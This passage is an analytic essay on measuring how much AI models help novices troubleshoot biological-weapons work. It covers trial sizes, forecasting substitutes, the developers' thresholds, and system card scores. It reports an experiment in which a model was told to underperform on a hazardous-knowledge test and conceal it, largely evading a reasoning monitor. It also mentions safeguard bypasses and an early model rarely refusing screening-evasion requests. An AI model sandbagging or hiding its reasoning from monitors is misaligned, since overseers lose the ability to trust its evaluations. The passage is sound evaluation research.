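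The best-resourced actors gain the least on a single fault but the most on the whole project, because they were already close to finishing. Weighting by harm therefore lowers the average gain for faults and raises it for projects. The last column is more relevant to a release decision, though it relies on the assumption that the faults are independent.

Nobody knows the real shares, but evaluators can at least publish the result for each set of resources so that readers can apply their own weights. In this example, whatever the weights, the average per hundred faults is between 8 and 30, and the average for the project is between 11.4 and 14.9 points.

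### How many people it would take

Suppose that evaluators want to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one. They accept the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (two-sided), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent observations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to about 385, or about 390 with a slightly more careful formula. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and represent the 5% and the 80%.

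One person's results on ten faults are likely to be correlated, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation is 0.2, each group needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many observations as it would if the results were independent. That makes 1,092 attempted faults per group, or about 110 people with ten faults each. Six groups need about 660 people.

Giving each person more faults would reduce the required group size only a little. With 20 faults per person, each group would still need 94 people, and even with an unlimited number it would need 78. The correlation affects group size more. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and at virus production when they planned the 2025 trial. At that value, each group here would need about 180 people.

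The 16 studies mentioned in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants in total, the same number as one group in this design. Some well-known studies have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three groups and a laboratory trial with eight participants.

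Two recommendations would make the study even larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold for announcing a new effect (0.005 instead of 0.05), because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Following either recommendation would raise the number to about 180 people per group, and following both would raise it to about 270. If the study will inform a decision about safeguards, the extra people seem better used to avoid missing a danger.

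Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest planning the study around the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. Detecting an effect that large would take far fewer people, but a fivefold improvement isn't possible for single faults here. Someone who fixes 40% of faults without AI could improve to at most 100%, which is 2.5 times as many.

They also recommend testing whether the effect falls within limits set in advance, rather than concluding that a model is harmless because a difference was not statistically significant. With 110 people per group, evaluators could rule out a gain of 10 points only if the observed gain was below about 4.

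The last comparison in the list of six needs more people, because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. To detect that a specialist reduces AI's gain by 10 points, the study would need about twice as many people in each of the four groups involved. If the reduction is as large as in the hundred-fault example, where the gain falls from 30 to 8, then 110 people per group is plenty.

Evaluators could recruit fewer people by having each participant attempt five faults with AI and five without. Each person's results with AI would be compared with their own results without it, so a little over 60 people in total would be enough, instead of 220. Half the participants could start without AI to balance the order, but the other half would apply what they had learned from the model to the faults they attempted without it, so the study would probably understate what AI adds.

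Romero-Severson and colleagues think that statistical power matters less in a descriptive study, where researchers watch each participant closely, than in one that tests a hypothesis. Their ten-person pilot uncovered the problem of the imaginary red button, which a table of success rates would not have shown. A small study of this kind would be a sensible first stage. It could show whether the faults are far too easy or too hard, and give a rough idea of the correlation, before anyone recruits 660 people based on a guess.

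### METR's lessons from the 2025 trial

In February 2026, METR published five lessons from a researcher on the Active Site trial, who describes them as personal views. The first is that a careful trial takes many weeks to run, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

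He argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the estimated cost of creating two well-known biology benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). METR points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which limits the long-run savings from rerunning a benchmark on each new model.

A study with human help would cost more because it would need about 500 more participants than the 2025 trial. The two specialist groups alone would take up to 880 hours of specialists' time. Coordinating the forum staff, the delays and the planted faults would also require more skilled organisers, whom METR considers to be in shortest supply.

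METR also recommends recording predictions before the results are known. The 2025 result was informative partly because experts had predicted a larger effect beforehand. For a six-group study, evaluators could ask forecasters to predict each group's success rate and to say how much different results would change their estimate of the risk. These records would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

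### Cheaper substitutes

Forecasts could also replace some trials. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the 2025 trial.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
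| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy. The virologists mostly misjudged how well beginners do without AI. Their median forecasts with and without AI were 10 points apart, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so the two groups nearly agreed on how much AI would add. An evaluator who needs success rates should be wary of asking only specialists in the subject, who may have forgotten how hard it was to learn.

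After seeing the results, respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are so close to the last result that they add little information about newer models.

Simulated users would be cheaper still. Evaluators could have one AI model simulate a beginner facing a planted fault, revealing only what a beginner would notice, while another model provides help. They could run thousands of these conversations overnight for each new release. But the simulated beginner may describe symptoms too well, recognise good advice too easily, and never make physical mistakes such as spilling something. Before using the simulation between human studies, evaluators would have to check that it reproduces real people's results on faults they had not used to tune it.

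As another shortcut, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past human studies. They would reserve new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. This is a reasonable long-term plan, but there are still few human studies, and they use different tasks and baselines. A formula that uses several benchmarks and is fitted to a dozen past results could match those results almost perfectly but predict new ones badly.

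Evaluators can take beginners' questions from the transcripts of an earlier trial, send them to a newer model, and check whether it now identifies the fault. If the faults were planted, they could score the replies automatically. The method becomes less reliable after the first reply, because a better answer would have changed what the participant did and asked next. It also doesn't measure how people do without AI, so it can show that a model has improved but not how much it adds to a forum or a specialist. Of the four substitutes, this one seems the most useful soon after a trial, since the data already exist and the questions come from real beginners.

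### Volunteers and people with something to hide

Paid volunteers may behave very differently from someone with a harmful aim. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit the people they worry about most, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of stand-ins. Participants in the 2025 trial received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. They attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but someone committed to a cause might keep working for a year.

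Greater motivation would probably raise success both with and without AI, so its effect on the difference between the two is uncertain. Evaluators can partly test this by offering some participants a much larger bonus for each fault they fix. If AI raises success by about the same amount at both bonus levels, motivation is less of a concern, at least within the range of motivation that bonuses can produce.

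Skill with AI may matter as much. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects little uplift for somebody who has never used AI, and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. Evaluators can measure this skill beforehand and spread experienced users evenly across the study groups.

Secrecy is a larger problem for this design than for earlier trials, because volunteers will talk freely to a forum or a specialist. Evaluators could give some volunteers a harmless secret, such as which of three products their circuit belongs to, and reduce their bonus if the person helping them guesses it. The drop in faults fixed would roughly measure how much caution hinders troubleshooting. Applying the same rule to conversations with the model would show whether caution hinders troubleshooting less there.

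Suppose the need for secrecy also means that actors with enough money for everything can get a specialist's help only one time in ten. By the formula for hired experts, the model then helps them fix an extra 21.5 faults per hundred instead of 8. The average weighted by number of actors rises only from 25.7 to 27.1, but the average weighted by expected harm rises from 15.4 to 23.5. An evaluator who cares mostly about well-funded groups therefore needs a good estimate of how often specialists would turn those groups away, which a study of volunteers can't provide.

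## How developers and institutes use the results

Developers rarely have a study like that when they decide whether to release a model. They compare test scores, reports from outside testers and sometimes results from a small trial against thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold is a level of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or limits on who may use the model. Companies usually define their biology thresholds by how much a model helps somebody, so these thresholds imply a baseline for what that person could do without the model, even if the company hasn't stated it.

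### What the thresholds compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

The date excludes ChatGPT and everything after it, and it doesn't change when new models come out. The word "tools" presumably covers search engines, papers and forums (which were still busy in 2021), but OpenAI doesn't mention consultants or colleagues. The person in this baseline can search as much as they like but has nobody to hire. In the example of a hundred faults, the model adds 23 for such a person, compared with 8 for someone who also has an expert. It is unclear whether "unlimited" includes time.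 If it does, help that only makes a project faster would hardly count.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats this definition and adds examples. At this level, a model's help is like talking to a subject-matter expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and leads to successful troubleshooting. A model that troubleshoots only common failures belongs in the tier below. OpenAI therefore uses experts as a standard for the model to reach and doesn't count them among the help a person may already have.

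Anthropic's two thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. "Significantly" implies a comparison, but the definition doesn't specify a date or list the resources to compare the model against.

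*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas' record of a policy change, describes how Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. The earlier version was about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts. To meet the current one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the two versions require different calculations. In the hundred-fault example, the model could almost replace the expert, yet it adds little for someone who already has one. The new threshold may still be harder to meet, because few specialists are world-leading.

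| Threshold | Who gets the help | Stated baseline | Human experts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Unlimited access to tools | Not mentioned | 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None | The user may be one | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | Not mentioned | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Developers of a novel weapon | None | The standard the model must match | None |

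As written, none of these baselines changes as the market changes. The undated ones can still shift in practice, because an assessor who asks in 2026 whether a model helps "significantly" may be comparing it with what people could already do in 2026.

### Troubleshooting scores in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI assumes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes four tests of these skills. For three of them, the "indicative threshold" is roughly the 80th percentile among experts. For the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

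| Test | Comparison group | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108) | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

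TroubleshootingBench probably comes closest to measuring help that a search engine can't give. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They then invented realistic mistakes, such as mixing a sample badly, and described the failed result. ProtocolQA contains glaring errors in common published protocols. It was the only one of the four tests on which Astra fell short of the threshold even with refusals counted as correct, although a model trained on published text might be expected to do better on it than on TroubleshootingBench. Different experts set the thresholds for these two tests, so the contrast may not mean much.

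Astra's training makes it decline some questions that a dangerous user might ask, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as a right answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's score is well below the threshold, but the upper bound is well above it.

A later release provides a check on that adjustment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to organisations it has approved, has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. On the same test, it scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. Rosalind answered more of the questions, and its adjusted score was five points lower than Astra's, so OpenAI had probably been giving Astra credit for some answers it would have got wrong. Rosalind's unadjusted score is one question short of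 the threshold, but that gap shouldn't decide anything, because chance can move a score on a 60-question test by about ten points either way.

OpenAI concluded that three of Astra's four results were above their thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, and that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change this conclusion. It also said that two of the tests might be saturated, meaning models now score too high on them for the results to be very informative, and that it might retire them. One was TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included eight weeks later.

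GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement in biology. SecureBio's most consequential finding was that, with OpenAI's external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

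OpenAI is also adding tests of more advanced research skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory workflow. These may be good tests for the Critical level, but they can't measure what a novice gains because they involve no novice user.

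Anthropic relies more on exercises with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the 5.1 model discussed earlier. Participants had 16 hours to write a report on one of two scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

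The 15 days are somewhat like an expert-hour equivalent, but they are the graders' estimate rather than a measurement. The baseline is also unclear. "Without Mythos 5.2" could mean without any AI or with the older Opus 5.5, which would presumably have saved much of the same time. The participants' own views have the same ambiguity. Thirteen of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but some of them might have managed with Opus 5.5.

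Trials with a comparison group are less common. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. That count is now out of date, and it evidently excluded OpenAI's trial with GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and the comparison group had only basic internet resources. Neither this trial nor any of the four tests in the Astra card had a group with human advisers.

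### Ruling out and ruling in

Developers usually reason that a model able to give serious help would do well on these tests, so a low score is good evidence that it can't. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model may do well on written questions without being much use to a beginner at the bench. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has.

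A score below the threshold can be stronger evidence than a score above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models would give novices serious help, and that 19 of those 20 score above the threshold, as do 48 of the other 80. Then only 1 of the 33 models below the threshold would give serious help, but 48 of the 67 above it would not.

| | Would give serious help | Would not | Share that would help |
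|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the threshold | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Score above the threshold | 19 | 48 | 28% |

A low score cuts the probability from 20% to 3%, while a high score raises it only to 28%. If every model passed the test, a high score would leave the probability at 20%, so a saturated test is of little use.

When a model scores high, a company can run a longer study or apply safeguards without waiting for one. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the uplift described in the company's policy, according to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no verdicts. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card.

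The case for precaution rests mainly on timing and the consequences of being wrong. A laboratory trial takes months, while a company may release several models in a year. A company can later relax safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack. OpenAI admits in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse, but argues that the stakes justify acting anyway. The 2025 laboratory trial isn't a strong reason to wait, since newer models reportedly no longer make some of the mistakes that held its participants back.

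Precaution also hinders legitimate research. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on the tacit-knowledge test, and many people who ask such questions are scientists with good reasons. Companies reduce this problem by giving approved users a less restricted version, as OpenAI does with Rosalind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic releases one model in two forms, with tighter limits on biology in the version for general use.

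Safeguards may also fail. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. This took an expert ten minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second. In the formula for hired experts, this kind of improvement lowers m, the probability that a malicious user gets the model's help, but not to zero.

Critics complain that this procedure measures absolute ability instead of marginal uplift. OpenAI defines High as a gain over the tools of 2021, but none of its four tests includes people answering the questions with those tools. The tests compare the model with experts, which can overstate or understate the gain.

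The usual objection is that a model may outperform the experts and still add little, if its users could have found the same answers elsewhere or can't put its advice into practice. On this point, the procedure at least errs on the side of caution.

The opposite error, taking a low score to mean that a model gives novices little help, gets less attention. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the web scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model that scored 25% would fall below OpenAI's threshold of 31%, yet a novice who copied its answers would gain about 20 points. A model can therefore score too low to match a good expert and still give a novice meaningful help. Astra's 41% on ProtocolQA is similarly hard to interpret, because OpenAI's card doesn't report how novices would score on that test with a search engine. Astra could add a great deal if they would score 10%,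 but almost nothing if they would score 40%.

This would be fairly easy to fix. Developers could give each test to novices who have only the web and set the threshold as a gain over the novices' score. They could reuse that score for later models, at least until the web changed too much. The test would still be a written one, but it would measure something closer to what the threshold describes.

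A low score also has to reflect the model's real ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperformed on purpose in the real assessments, but it weakens the assumption that a low score proves inability.

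Another complaint is that companies don't always specify what result would change their decision. In his post on Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never gives the number that would have counted as crossing it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends more tests involving people, new CB-2 evaluations developed with third parties, and independent risk assessments. OpenAI does publish its numbers, which makes its decisions easier to check. However, those numbers are only useful if the tests are good, and OpenAI thinks two of its four tests may no longer be informative.

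### When AI is already one of the resources

An evaluator has to decide whether the baseline should include AI tools that people already have. In 2021 almost nobody had an AI model to help with a failed experiment, but in 2026 a person can use last year's models, download an open one, or read the AI summary above their search results.

Suppose 20% of novices would finish a project with 2021 tools, and a company then releases three models, each a little better than the last.

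| Best help available | Novices who finish | Gain over the previous row | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 20% | | |
| First model | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second model | 30% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third model | 35% | 5 points | 15 points |

If the company's rule is to add safeguards whenever a model adds 10 points, it will add them at the second model if it uses the fixed baseline, but never if it compares each model with the previous one.

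Comparing a new model with the previous one measures the effect of a single release. If the company withheld the third model, 30% of novices would still finish with the second, so withholding it would lower the share who finish by only 5 points. Comparing the new model with a fixed baseline from before AI measures the total rise in risk. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs this figure because it has to deal with the full 15-point increase. If every developer uses only the smaller figure for its own release, nobody takes responsibility for the total.

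Anthropic often makes the smaller comparison, between a new model and its existing ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes the model as not advancing the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic said much the same of Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it described Claude Opus 5 as not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This shortcut is sensible when the new model is no more capable and its safeguards are at least as good. It works less well for a series of small improvements. The graders' estimate for Mythos 5.2 is 15 days, 6.6 more than for Opus 5.5, and thezvi, who calls the improvements modest, doubts that Anthropic would notice with this method when they add up to something serious.

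An older model belongs in a malicious person's baseline only if it would help them. If safeguards on the first two models in the table stop every malicious user, such a person still has a 20% chance of finishing, and a third model released without safeguards would add the full 15 points. A company therefore can't use its own well-guarded models as evidence that a less guarded one adds little.

Open models belong in that baseline because a determined user can remove their safeguards. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. Neither estimate establishes that the gap is the same for laboratory troubleshooting. If it is, safeguards on the best closed model keep its abilities from a determined user for about four months.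 Someone who started a year-long project when that model was released could use an equally good open model for the last eight months.

A four-month delay can still be valuable. The institute calls it an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can strengthen defences before a capability becomes cheap and widespread. The delay is worth much less if they don't.

OpenAI's threshold stays fixed at 2021, but its policy lets it lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised policy, though some praised OpenAI for publishing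 it.

The condition about overall risk again depends on a moving baseline. Once a dangerous open model is available, relaxing almost any single safeguard seems to add little risk by comparison. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer would then require little of OpenAI, because an open model may have hardly any working safeguards. The clause is easier to defend where a safeguard would block honest scientists but only send malicious users to the open model.

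Fixed baselines also have problems. Evaluators can't give today's participants the web as it was in 2021. Once models pass a fixed threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them, so a new model counts as High whether it adds nothing to what people can already download or doubles their chances of success.

A trial could answer both questions by giving one group the web without AI, a second group the web and the best open model, and a third group the web and the new model. If 20% of the first group, 30% of the second and 35% of the third finished, the total gain would be 15 percentage points. Ten of those points would come from a model anyone can already download, so safeguards on the new model could affect only the other five.
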